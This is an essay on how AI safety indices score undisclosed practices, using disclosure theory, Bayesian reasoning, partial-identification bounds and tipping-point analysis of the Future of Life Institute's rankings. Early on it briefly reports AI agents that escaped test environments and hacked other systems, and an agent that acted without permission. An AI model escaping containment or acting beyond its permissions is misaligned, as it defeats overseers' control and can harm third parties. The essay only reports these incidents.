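Suppose Company A has 10 serious incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while Company B has 20 and detects 20%. If both publish everything they find, A reports 8 incidents and B reports 4. B looks twice as safe although it had twice as many incidents. B hasn't concealed anything, so asking it to be more open wouldn't correct the comparison.

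A similar bias may affect assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Regulators have good reason to look into such incidents, but a scorecard that counted investigations would rank both companies below any rival that had similar incidents and failed to notice or disclose them. Nobody outside the other companies knows whether such a rival exists.

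Disclosing problems doesn't always lower a company's score. Reviewers for the 2026 Index credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers, and with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The Institute also listed OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use of its systems among the company's strengths. Reviewers who read a description of an incident can make allowances for how it came to light, which is much harder when they see only the number of incidents.

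### Whether silence is bad news

Economists have an argument for assuming that undisclosed information is unfavourable. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who knows the quality of a product and a buyer who doesn't. The salesman can conceal facts but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can check them or because the law forbids false advertising. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best strategy is to assume that the salesman hides only very unfavourable facts. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

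Suppose equal numbers of companies deserve an A (4), B (3), C (2), D (1) and F (0), and each company knows its own grade. If no company publishes proof of its grade, readers can only give every company the average, 2. The A and B companies deserve more, so they publish proof. The average among the silent companies is now (2 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 1, so the C companies publish too. The average then falls to 0.5, so the D companies also publish. Only the F companies are still silent, and readers know that a silent company deserves an F.

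If AI companies behaved like this, graders could give every blank the lowest mark and be right. But Milgrom's result requires published claims to be reliable, and graders take company reports on trust. It also requires readers to be able to detect withholding, and system cards don't list the tests that a company ran but left out. Companies may write system cards more like the salesman in another version of Milgrom's model, who reports the most favourable information and withholds the rest.

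Later models cover the case where publishing harms a company, as Robert Verrecchia assumed in 1983. Suppose publishing helps rivals or attackers, which hurts the company as much as losing 1.2 grade points. The A companies still publish, since they gain 2 points over the average. The average among the silent companies then falls to 1.5, so the B companies publish too, because they now gain 1.5 points. The remaining C, D and F companies average 1. A C company would gain only 1 point by publishing, less than the 1.2 it would lose, so it stays silent. Readers then can't tell a C company from an F company. If publishing did more harm, even better companies would stay silent.

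Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that has no commercial value to competitors, such as forecasts of annual earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast to withhold. To adapt the grades example, suppose half the companies at every level have never measured their own quality, while the other half have measured it and could publish the result at no cost. The A, B and C companies that know their grades publish them. The D and F companies that know theirs stay silent, and investors can't distinguish them from the companies with nothing to publish. The average quality of all the silent companies is about 1.6, which is higher than a D or an F, so the D and F companies would gain nothing by publishing.

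Dye's explanation needs some adjustment for AI safety. A manager without an earnings forecast may have done nothing wrong, but a company that has never tested its model for dangerous capabilities has neglected an important practice. Graders can therefore mark a company down for a missing test without knowing whether it didn't run the test or withheld the result, but they need to determine which before drawing conclusions about how dangerous its model is.

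Full disclosure also depends on readers being suspicious of silence, and they aren't always suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory games where a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, contrary to the prediction that they would reveal everything. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too generous towards silent senders, at least without repeated feedback.

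Graders of AI companies rarely get that kind of feedback. A reviewer who gives a silent company the benefit of the doubt may never learn whether the company deserved it. However, reviewers are experts who read long evidence sheets, so they may be warier than people playing a laboratory game. The experiments also concerned information that senders definitely had. Companies have other reasons for silence about model security, so extreme scepticism there could be as mistaken as generosity.

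### How much to infer from a blank

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to combine these considerations. The chance that a silent company has strong practice is:

P(strong | silent) = P(silent | strong) × P(strong) / P(silent)

Suppose half of all companies are strong on some practice. Strong companies publish evidence 60% of the time and weak ones 10%, so they are silent 40% and 90% of the time. The chance that a silent company is strong is then:

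(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.65 = 0.31

Here, a company's silence suggests weak safety practices, but nearly a third of silent companies have strong ones. Giving every silent company the lowest mark would be unfair to those strong companies.

Now suppose the practice is security, and the companies that take it most seriously also have the strictest publication rules for staff. Strong companies publish 10% of the time and weak ones 30%. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.45 / 0.80, or 0.56, that a silent company is strong, so silence is weak evidence of good security. The table adds two other cases, again with half of all companies strong.

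| Situation | Strong companies that publish | Weak companies that publish | Chance that a silent company is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise good practice | 60% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Almost nobody publishes | 5% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Publication is unrelated to quality | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Secrecy restrains strong companies | 10% | 30% | 0.56 |

When almost no companies publish, a company's silence is weak evidence about its safety practices, even if strong companies are five times as likely to publish as weak ones.

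The answer also depends on how common strong practice is. If only one company in five is strong, the chance that a silent company is strong falls from 0.31 to 0.10 when companies advertise good practice, and from 0.56 to 0.24 when secrecy keeps strong companies quiet. A silent company is probably weak in both situations, although in the second its silence still slightly raises the chance that it is strong.

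These rates are all invented. Graders can't work out the real ones from published evidence, because they would need to know how many of the silent companies are strong. They can still ask which situation is most plausible for each indicator. External testing is fairly safe to advertise, and a company that has paid for a thorough independent test will usually want people to know, so a blank on external testing should count against a company. If graders treated a blank on weight protection the same way, they could penalise the companies that are best at keeping secrets.

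## How graders score a blank

When a company says nothing about a practice, graders must decide how to treat the empty cell before they can calculate a score. They can score it zero, skip it and average the rest, or let a reviewer decide what it means.

Take an imaginary company in an assessment with ten equally weighted indicators, on the Future of Life Institute's scale. Graders have evidence on six of them, where the company averages 3.0, and the other four are blank. If graders give each blank the value *x*, the company's score is:

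(6 × 3.0 + 4*x*) / 10 = 1.8 + 0.4*x*

| What graders do with the blanks | Value each blank receives | Score | Letter grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | 0 | 1.8 | C- |
| Skip them | 3.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Let a reviewer decide | The reviewer's guess, such as 1.0 | 2.2 | C |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the grade ranges from C- to B. Another company with evidence on all ten indicators and an average of 2.0 would finish just ahead of this company if graders scored blanks as zero, and a full grade behind it if they skipped blanks.

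### Scoring it zero

Graders who score a blank as zero treat the company as if it didn't follow the practice at all. Wang and colleagues used this rule in their study of the White House commitments, where the average score was 53%. A company got a 0 on an indicator if the researchers found no documentation, or found only documentation too thin or vague to judge. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363. The whole team then discussed the rest.

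Some of the zeros look odd as descriptions of what companies do. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. Taken literally, the scores mean that the other 14 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, don't empower theirs. Salesforce got a 0 for including AI in its bug bounty because it doesn't specify that the bounty covers its AI systems. The bounty may well cover them, and one more sentence on Salesforce's website might have earned the point.

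Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving any public evidence. They defend the rule by noting that the commitments were high-profile and public, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also consider it fairer to use only what companies disclose themselves, because each company then controls its own score.

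The case for scoring a blank as 0 is strongest for the seven indicators on public reporting. If a company promised to report its model's limitations and nobody can find the report, a 0 is correct unless the search missed something. The case is much weaker for the three indicators on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored 0. The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to describe how.

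Removing those three indicators for every company would raise the average score by about 3 percentage points, to 56.7% (245 of the 432 points available to the 16 companies on the other 27 indicators). The effect varies by company. The table shows the six highest scorers.

| Company | Points on model weights (out of 3) | Score on all 30 indicators | Score on the other 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 83.3% | 85.2% |
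| Anthropic | 2 | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| Google | 1 | 76.7% | 81.5% |
| Microsoft | 2 | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Amazon | 1 | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Meta | 0 | 66.7% | 74.1% |

Without the security indicators, Google ties with Anthropic, and Meta passes Amazon and ties with Microsoft. Neither column is obviously right, because the zeros may penalise Meta for security work it did but never described, while removing the indicators takes away credit Microsoft earned by describing its own.

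(The study contradicts itself about Palantir, which gets 0% for model-weight security in the text but all three points in the table of individual scores. Counting those points would raise the security average from 17% to 23%. It wouldn't affect the 56.7%, which leaves security out.)

A practice can also be irrelevant to a company, and Wang and colleagues scored these cases less consistently. Eight of the companies didn't develop models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark, but the researchers gave them full marks on all four watermarking indicators. Yet companies that largely don't develop models, and so may have few weights to protect, got zeros for weight security. Excluding the eight companies' automatic watermarking points would lower the overall average to about 50%. The study's headline figure could therefore move by 3 points in either direction, depending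 on how the researchers scored cells with no real evidence.

The zero rule also makes one of the study's main findings harder to interpret. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Members may have better practices, but they may also be better at documenting them. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, and membership was itself the main way to earn one of the 30 points. The gap between the averages is about ten points out of 30, so the membership point explains little of it. It is hard to say how much of the rest reflects documentation.

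### Skipping it

When graders skip a blank, they average only the indicators with evidence. Suppose a company has evidence on *k* of *n* indicators and averages *V* on them. Filling each blank with *V* would give:

[*kV* + (*n* − *k*)*V*] / *n* = *V*

This is the same score as before. Graders who skip a blank therefore assume, like those who drop an indicator, that hidden practices are exactly as good as visible ones, but they assume it only for the company with the blanks.

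The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, has used this rule for years in its annual ranking of economies by innovation. The *Global Innovation Index 2026* (WIPO, 2026) covers 139 economies. Statisticians at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre audit the ranking. The *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index's developers have always chosen not to estimate missing data, so that the method stays transparent and others can repeat it. The auditors call this a form of "shadow" imputation, because leaving a gap unfilled in effect fills it with an average.

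Which average graders use depends on how the index is built. The innovation index groups its 78 indicators into sub-pillars and pillars, and a blank takes the average of the other indicators in its own group. Lagüera González and colleagues warn that the available data in an incomplete pillar may then dominate, which sometimes biases an economy's rank up or down. Suppose the imaginary AI company's ten indicators belong to two domains of five. It has evidence on all five in the first domain, averaging 3.2, but on only one in the second, where it scores 2.0. Its average over the six is still 3.0. If graders skip blanks within each domain and then average the domains, its score is (3.2 + 2.0) / 2, or 2.6, and half of that score depends on a single indicator.

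To find out how much such choices mattered, the auditors filled the gaps with estimates from other data and ran 5,000 simulations, in which they also varied the weights and the averaging formula. The range containing 90% of the simulated ranks was less than 10 places wide for 85 of the 139 economies and more than 20 places wide for seven. Brunei, which the index ranked 88th, had a range of 33 places. Most of the economies that were sensitive to the treatment of gaps had a lot of missing data, but Côte d'Ivoire's rank for innovation outputs depended heavily on the estimation method even though the country lacked only 8% of the indicators.

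The innovation index limits this by excluding economies with too many gaps in their data. To be ranked, an economy needs data on at least 66% of the input indicators and 66% of the output indicators, along with minimum coverage within each pillar. An older rule required only 60% of all indicators combined (Saisana and Domínguez-Torreiro, 2017, *Joint Research Centre Statistical Audit of the 2017 Global Innovation Index*). In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places, and Lagüera González and colleagues credit the stricter rule for the improvement since then.

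The imaginary company, with evidence on six of ten indicators, would fail the 66% test. This would be awkward in an assessment of AI companies, because a company that published very little would disappear from the ranking instead of coming last, and some companies would surely prefer no grade to an F. The innovation index also has fewer gaps, since 110 of its economies have at least 80% of the data.

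Skipping a blank has an advantage over dropping the indicator, because graders can keep an indicator that covers only some companies. The innovation index includes an indicator on the entertainment and media market, although only 45% of economies have data for it. An AI assessment could keep an indicator on weight security and use it for the few companies that publish something about it.

But publishing could lower those companies' scores. Suppose the imaginary company's six known scores are 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. If graders skip blanks, withholding the evidence behind the two 2s would raise its overall score from 3.0 to 3.5. Under this rule, any result below a company's own average lowers its overall score, so a company scores highest by publishing only its strongest work. If graders counted blanks as zero, withholding the same evidence would lower the imaginary company's overall score from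 1.8 to 1.4.

Skipping blanks works only where graders can find evidence of bad practice as well as good, so Wang and colleagues could not have done it either. Every 0 in their study means that they lacked sufficient documentation. If they had skipped those cells, only the 1s would have remained, and every company would have scored 100%, including Apple, which earned 4 points out of 30.

### Leaving it to the reviewer

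Reviewers for the AI Safety Index grade whole domains, so they have no rule for scoring a blank. This approach assumes that an expert can infer something sensible from the company's other practices, its legal setting and the likely reasons for its silence. That is reasonable in principle, since a blank on external testing doesn't mean the same thing as a blank on security, but two reviewers can interpret the same blank differently.

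The Future of Life Institute reports that in the Governance & Accountability domain in Summer 2026, the weaker companies' grades depended mostly on missing evidence, and reviewers disagreed about how to interpret it. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that there were also no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at these companies.

Both observations are accurate, but they suggest different grades, because a lack of evidence looks like a failing for a whistleblowing policy and a clean record for retaliation against employees. Scoring every blank as zero would cause the same problem, since zero is the worst possible result for "protects whistleblowers" and the best for "cases of retaliation". The clean record is weak evidence here, however, because the Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai or DeepSeek, and a company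 without one has fewer ways for a complaint to surface.

All three companies received an F in the domain. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, although reviewers had documented evidence that it retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault. Reviewers may have credited Alibaba for something else, such as its security team, or thought that having no visible governance was worse than having a flawed record, but the published grades don't show which.

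A company can receive an F even when the reviewers disagree. If two reviewers gave it an F and a third gave it a D+, the mean would be 0.43, and the Institute's table would still show an F. To its credit, the Institute discloses the disagreement in its text, but outsiders can't tell how wide it was without the individual grades.

Reviewers may also treat blanks differently from one domain to another. Meta received a D- in Current Harms, where its flagship model had no results on any of the four safety benchmarks among the domain's nine indicators. The Future of Life Institute's account of the reviewers' comments on Meta covers children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million, and sexual conversations with its chatbots, but not the missing benchmarks. Perhaps the reviewers skipped them and judged Meta on its record of harm. In Risk Assessment, by contrast, the grading scale defines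 an F as no credible assessment, which encourages reviewers to score a blank as zero.

### When silence is an indicator

The Index also grades nonresponse directly, through an indicator for whether a company completed the Future of Life Institute's own survey. This indicator can never be blank, because the Institute always knows who replied.

The indicator belongs to Information Sharing, so with even weights it makes up one sixtieth of the overall score. The difference between an A and an F on it is worth 4.0 / 60, or about 0.07 points. Some margins in the Index are smaller than that. Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't. xAI, which didn't answer either, scored 0.65, and another 0.07 would have raised it from an F to a D-. Reviewers don't weight indicators this mechanically, so the survey may have counted for more than this or for nothing.

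A company that ignores the survey can also lose points in other domains, because survey answers go into the evidence sheets for those domains. Most of the questions cover whistleblowing and external testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, for example, but reviewers could use survey answers to credit companies that hadn't. A company that doesn't reply may therefore lose a little for not replying and more for the missing answers. Penalizing it twice for the same omission is hard to justify if the aim is to measure safety practice.

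The indicator is still worth having because it gives companies credit for taking part, and so some reason to answer even when the answer is no. Without that credit, Z.ai's honest answer that it had commissioned no external testing would score the same as a blank if graders score blanks zero, and worse than a blank if they skip them. An honest no is also more useful to graders than a blank because they don't have to guess.

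### The case for zero

The best argument for scoring blanks as zero is that no company can then raise its score by hiding something, and publishing creditable evidence can only help. Publishing can also take little effort. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, and they note that other companies could do the same. They also argue that companies could say more about security, because each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company. This is fair evidence that a short public statement is possible, although making one may be harder for some companies than for others.

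Zero is also a cautious choice for readers who mainly want to avoid trusting a careless company, because scoring a blank as zero can make a company look worse than it is but never better. Skipping the blank can make the company look either better or worse than it is.

Scoring blanks as zero sometimes estimates a company's practice better than skipping them. Let *H* be the imaginary company's true average on its four blanks. Its full score is 1.8 + 0.4*H*, so scoring the blanks zero makes the result too low by 0.4*H*, while skipping them makes it too high by 0.4 × (3.0 − *H*), or too low if *H* is above 3.0. The two errors are the same size when *H* is 1.5, and zero is closer to the truth below that. With any number of blanks, zero is closer whenever the company's hidden practices are less than half as good as its visible ones. Such a gap seems plausible for external testing, which companies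 like to advertise, but unlikely for security at a company that otherwise does careful work.

The main objection to scoring a blank as zero is that it presents a lack of evidence as a lack of practice. Wang and colleagues carefully define their scores as measures of public documentation, but in their abstract they refer to "systemically poor performance" on model-weight security. A reader could easily conclude that 11 companies leave their weights unprotected. A policymaker who believed this might demand that companies introduce controls they already have, when it would be more useful to demand proof that the controls work.

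The rule can also favour companies, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for documented steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. Companies that respond to this kind of scoring may improve their documents more than their practices.

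Graders can avoid much of the confusion and keep most of the incentive by recording "no evidence found" separately from "no". The imaginary company's entry could then read 1.8 out of 4.3, with four of ten indicators undocumented, and readers who preferred another rule could apply it themselves. Wang and colleagues come close to this by releasing all 480 scores with a justification for each, so anyone can recalculate their average without the security indicators.

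## How far the hidden part could move a score or a ranking

Readers can work out how wrong a score could be from an entry such as "1.8 out of 4.3, with four of ten indicators undocumented". The company's full score would be 1.8 if it deserves zero on those four indicators, and 3.52 (1.8 + 0.4 × 4.3) if it deserves an A+ on all of them. Its grade therefore lies between a C- and a B+, whatever it does out of public view.

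The economist Charles Manski has studied limits of this kind since the late 1980s. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains the approach to philosophers of science. Analysts start with what they can conclude from the data without assuming anything about the missing part, then add assumptions and see how much each one narrows the range of possible answers.

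### Assuming nothing

Take the 100 imaginary companies from earlier, 40 with published evidence about external testing and 60 silent. If *s* is the fraction of the silent ones with strong testing, the overall fraction is:

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × *s*

Without assumptions, *s* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall fraction lies between 0.3 and 0.9. These are no-assumption bounds, the lowest and highest totals possible if the hidden part can take any value on the scale. For a proportion, the distance between the bounds always equals the missing share, here 0.6. If all 40 companies that published had strong testing, the bounds would be 0.4 and 1.0, and if none did, they would be 0 and 0.6.

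A larger sample wouldn't narrow the bounds, which would still be 0.6 apart with 10,000 companies if 6,000 of them were silent. Manski distinguishes this problem from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute would learn nothing about the practices missing from its evidence sheets by recruiting more reviewers to read them.

The reasoning also works for a weighted score. As before, *h* is the hidden share and *V* is a company's average on visible practices. If *M* is the top of the scale, the hidden average must lie between 0 and *M*, so:

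(1 − *h*)*V* ≤ full score ≤ (1 − *h*)*V* + *hM*

The bounds are *hM* apart. They exist only because grades have a minimum and a maximum. If an index counted the dollars a company spent on security, the hidden spending could be any amount, so there would be no upper bound.

Companies A and B from the earlier example had visible averages of 3.0 and 2.0, and each had a hidden share of 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 4, A's full score lies between 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8 and 1.8 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. B's lies between 1.2 and 2.8. The ranges overlap from 1.8 to 2.8, so the visible evidence can't determine which company is better. The two orders may not be equally likely, but the bounds don't include probabilities.

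In some assessments, the no-assumption bounds can't settle the order of any two companies. In the 2025 study of the White House commitments, every company would deserve 100% if it actually followed every practice on which it scored 0. Assuming that the published documents are accurate, the score OpenAI deserves could be anywhere from 83% to 100%, and Apple's could be from 13% to 100%. Any two companies' ranges would overlap because they all end at 100%.

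### What assumptions can add

The table shows how several assumptions about the hidden part would change the result for A and B.

| Assumption about the hidden part | Company A | Company B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Undetermined |
| No better than the visible part | 1.8 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 2.0 | Undetermined |
| At least as good as the visible part | 3.0 to 3.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | A ahead |
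| Half of it matches the visible part | 2.4 to 3.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | A ahead or level |
| Within 1 point of the visible part | 2.6 to 3.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | A ahead |
| Equal to the visible part | 3.0 | 2.0 | A ahead |

The last row gives a single number for each company and rests on the assumption graders implicitly make when they drop an indicator. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." In the example, A's hidden average was 1.0 and B's was 3.0, which made their full scores 2.2 and 2.4. Only the top row's ranges contain both scores. Every other row rests on an assumption that is false for at least one company, and four of them would have led a reader to the wrong conclusion.

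Analysts sometimes know the direction of a bias without knowing its size. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023), in *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes*, give an example in which the range of possible values stayed wide under one common assumption but became much narrower when they also assumed that the outcome was more common among people with missing data. Companies like to advertise external testing, so graders could make a similar assumption about it, but they could do so less easily about security.

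The row in which half of the hidden part matches the visible part is a simple version of a method in Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*. The method is for studies in which some people drop out for reasons related to the outcome and others for unrelated reasons, and researchers can't tell which are which. A researcher states what proportion of the missing data might be related to the outcome and allows only that part to take extreme values. The ranking of A and B cannot reverse as long as no more than half of the hidden part is allowed to take extreme values.

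Readers can also combine assessments to narrow the bounds. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose a second assessment of Company A covers half the weight of the same complete list and finds an average of 1.6. Its bounds are 0.8 and 2.8, which together with the earlier bounds put A's full score between 1.8 and 2.8. This works only if both assessments cover parts of the same complete list, with the same weights. SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index, for example, differ too much in scope to be combined this way.

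### Tipping points

A reader who uses the one-point assumption has to decide that one point is a reasonable limit. It is often easier to find the tipping point, which is the smallest departure from a stated assumption about the hidden part that would change the conclusion, and then judge whether a departure that large is believable.

If each company's hidden average equals its visible one, A leads by 3.0 to 2.0. If A's hidden average is instead *d* points lower than its visible one and B's is *d* points higher, their full scores are 3.0 − 0.4*d* and 2.0 + 0.4*d*. These are equal when 0.8*d* = 1.0, so the tipping point is 1.25 points. In general, the tipping point is the gap between the visible averages divided by 2*h*. A reader who thinks each company's hidden average is less than 1.25 points from its visible one can conclude that A is ahead.

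Medical researchers use the same method when patients drop out of a study. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* describes it for patients' own reports of their health. Researchers first estimate the missing scores as if they were missing at random. They then lower the estimates by a fixed amount, repeat the analysis, and continue with larger amounts until the treatment's apparent benefit disappears. They judge that amount against the smallest difference patients would care about.

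How far missing data could move a comparison depends on whose missing values the researchers change. *Effects of the Digital App* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a reminder app for people with mild cognitive impairment. About 42% of the app group and 38% of the comparison group lacked complete results at 18 months. The researchers added the same amount to the estimated scores in both groups and got similar results each time. But because the groups were missing similar shares of data, this change moves both averages by nearly the same amount and hardly tests the difference between them. A test of a safety ranking has to let the average scores for companies' hidden practices move in opposite directions.

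A tipping point, the value of the missing data at which a conclusion changes, can also be more useful than the extremes. *Clinical effectiveness of a digitally delivered balance program for older adults* (Phillips, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reported that people using Hinge Health's exercise program had 37% fewer falls than a comparison group. Hinge Health staff ran the study, and participants weren't randomly assigned. Fifty-six people in the exercise group dropped out. When the researchers assumed that each had fallen 12 times in three months, the highest number anyone had reported, the result reversed. But the benefit would have stayed statistically significant unless the dropouts had averaged at least 2 falls, a much more realistic figure to debate than 12. Those who stayed averaged 0.6.

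### A disputed tipping point

Researchers can agree on a tipping point and still disagree about what it means. The CodeBreaK 200 trial compared Amgen's lung-cancer drug sotorasib with docetaxel, an existing chemotherapy. Patients knew which drug they had been assigned. Reviewers at the FDA, the US drug regulator, noted that 23 of the 174 patients in the docetaxel group never received a dose, compared with 2 of 171 in the sotorasib group.

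Sotorasib appeared to reduce the risk of the cancer growing or the patient dying by about a third. But if the patients who left the docetaxel group had a better outlook than those who stayed, the trial would have made docetaxel look worse than it was. According to *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the FDA found that the result would no longer be positive if the early dropouts' risk was 55% lower than the model had assumed. Amgen called the FDA's assumptions too optimistic about the docetaxel group and presented a different tipping-point analysis in which the result looked more robust.

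Oodally and colleagues reconstructed the data from published graphs and also arrived at 55%. To help doctors judge this figure, they compared the dropouts' risk with that of patients taking sotorasib. The dropouts' risk would have had to be about a third lower, which seemed unlikely because they had few other treatments. But the docetaxel group's survival curve at the tipping point didn't look especially optimistic, which Oodally and colleagues thought might support the FDA's doubts. Using another method, they found that the result tipped if just five of about 21 early dropouts remained free of progression until the data cutoff.

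The FDA's advisers voted 10 to 2 that the result could not be reliably interpreted, and the agency declined to give full approval, according to Targeted Oncology (2024). Uneven dropout was one reason, and the FDA's record of the meeting also mentions scan assessments that favored sotorasib and patients who switched drugs early.

Oodally and colleagues recommend setting the rules for choosing the range of assumptions before seeing the results, so that the results don't influence which assumptions seem plausible. Researchers often don't justify their choices. Of nine trials in *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* that shifted missing outcomes by a chosen amount, only two gave any reason for the amount.

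### The Summer 2026 scores

The table gives the overall scores and domain grades from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
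| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

One way to test the ranking is to treat each company's overall score as the average of its scores on visible practices. This is a simplification, because reviewers may already have marked companies down for missing information. The hidden share in this test mostly represents practices that the Index leaves out for every company, such as spending on protecting model weights.

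Suppose company X leads company Y, and *H* is each company's hidden average. Y is better overall if:

*h*(*H*<sub>Y</sub> − *H*<sub>X</sub>) > (1 − *h*)(*V*<sub>X</sub> − *V*<sub>Y</sub>)

Y overtakes X only if Y's advantage on hidden practices, multiplied by their weight *h*, is greater than X's advantage on visible practices, *g*, multiplied by their weight, 1 − *h*. The Index's scale runs from 0 to 4.3, so Y's hidden average can exceed X's by at most 4.3. The order can therefore change only when *h* is greater than *g* / (4.3 + *g*).

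The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.38, so they can change places once *h* exceeds 0.38 / 4.68, or about 8%. The table gives this threshold for each pair of neighboring companies in the ranking and for the first and last companies. Its final column shows how far the lower-ranked company's hidden average would have to exceed the higher-ranked company's for the two to change places if *h* were 0.3.

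| Leader and follower | Visible gap | Hidden share above which the order can change | Hidden advantage needed at *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 0.38 | 8.1% | 0.89 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 5.9% | 0.63 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | 0.69 | 13.8% | 1.61 |
| Meta, Z.ai | 0.44 | 9.3% | 1.03 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud, xAI | 0.22 | 4.9% | 0.51 |
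| xAI, DeepSeek | 0.18 | 4.0% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.14 | 3.2% | 0.33 |
| Anthropic, Mistral | 2.33 | 35.1% | 5.44 (impossible) |

Z.ai's lead over Alibaba is so small that almost any difference in hidden practice could reverse it. Among companies ranked next to each other, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is the hardest to reverse. The Future of Life Institute presents Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh as a key finding. Meta now leads xAI by 0.67, so at *h* = 0.3, xAI would need a hidden average more than 1.56 points higher than Meta's to have the higher overall average.

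The domain grades help show whether OpenAI could plausibly have an advantage of 0.89 over Anthropic on hidden practices. Gaps of about this size do occur between the two companies, since Anthropic leads by a full grade in Governance & Accountability. But OpenAI doesn't have a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but both companies have a C+ there. OpenAI would therefore need a larger advantage on hidden practices than it has in any visible domain. That is possible if, say, its security is much better than Anthropic's, but nothing in the Index suggests it.

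### Ranges for all nine companies

With a hidden share of 0.3, each company's no-assumption bounds are 1.29 points apart. The last column is based on the assumption that each company's hidden average is within one point of its published score and no lower than zero.

| Company | Published score | No assumptions | Hidden average within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1.86 to 3.15 | 2.36 to 2.96 |
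| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.60 to 2.89 | 1.98 to 2.58 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.41 to 2.70 | 1.71 to 2.31 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.92 to 2.21 | 1.02 to 1.62 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.62 to 1.91 | 0.62 to 1.18 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.61 to 1.90 | 0.61 to 1.17 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.46 to 1.75 | 0.46 to 0.95 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.33 to 1.62 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.23 to 1.52 | 0.23 to 0.63 |

Nine companies make 36 pairs. Without assumptions, the order is certain for only four pairs: Anthropic is ahead of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and OpenAI is ahead of Mistral. With the one-point assumption, the order is certain for 22 pairs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all ahead of the other six companies, although Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is only just large enough to be certain. Anthropic is also ahead of Google DeepMind, but its lead over OpenAI remains uncertain.

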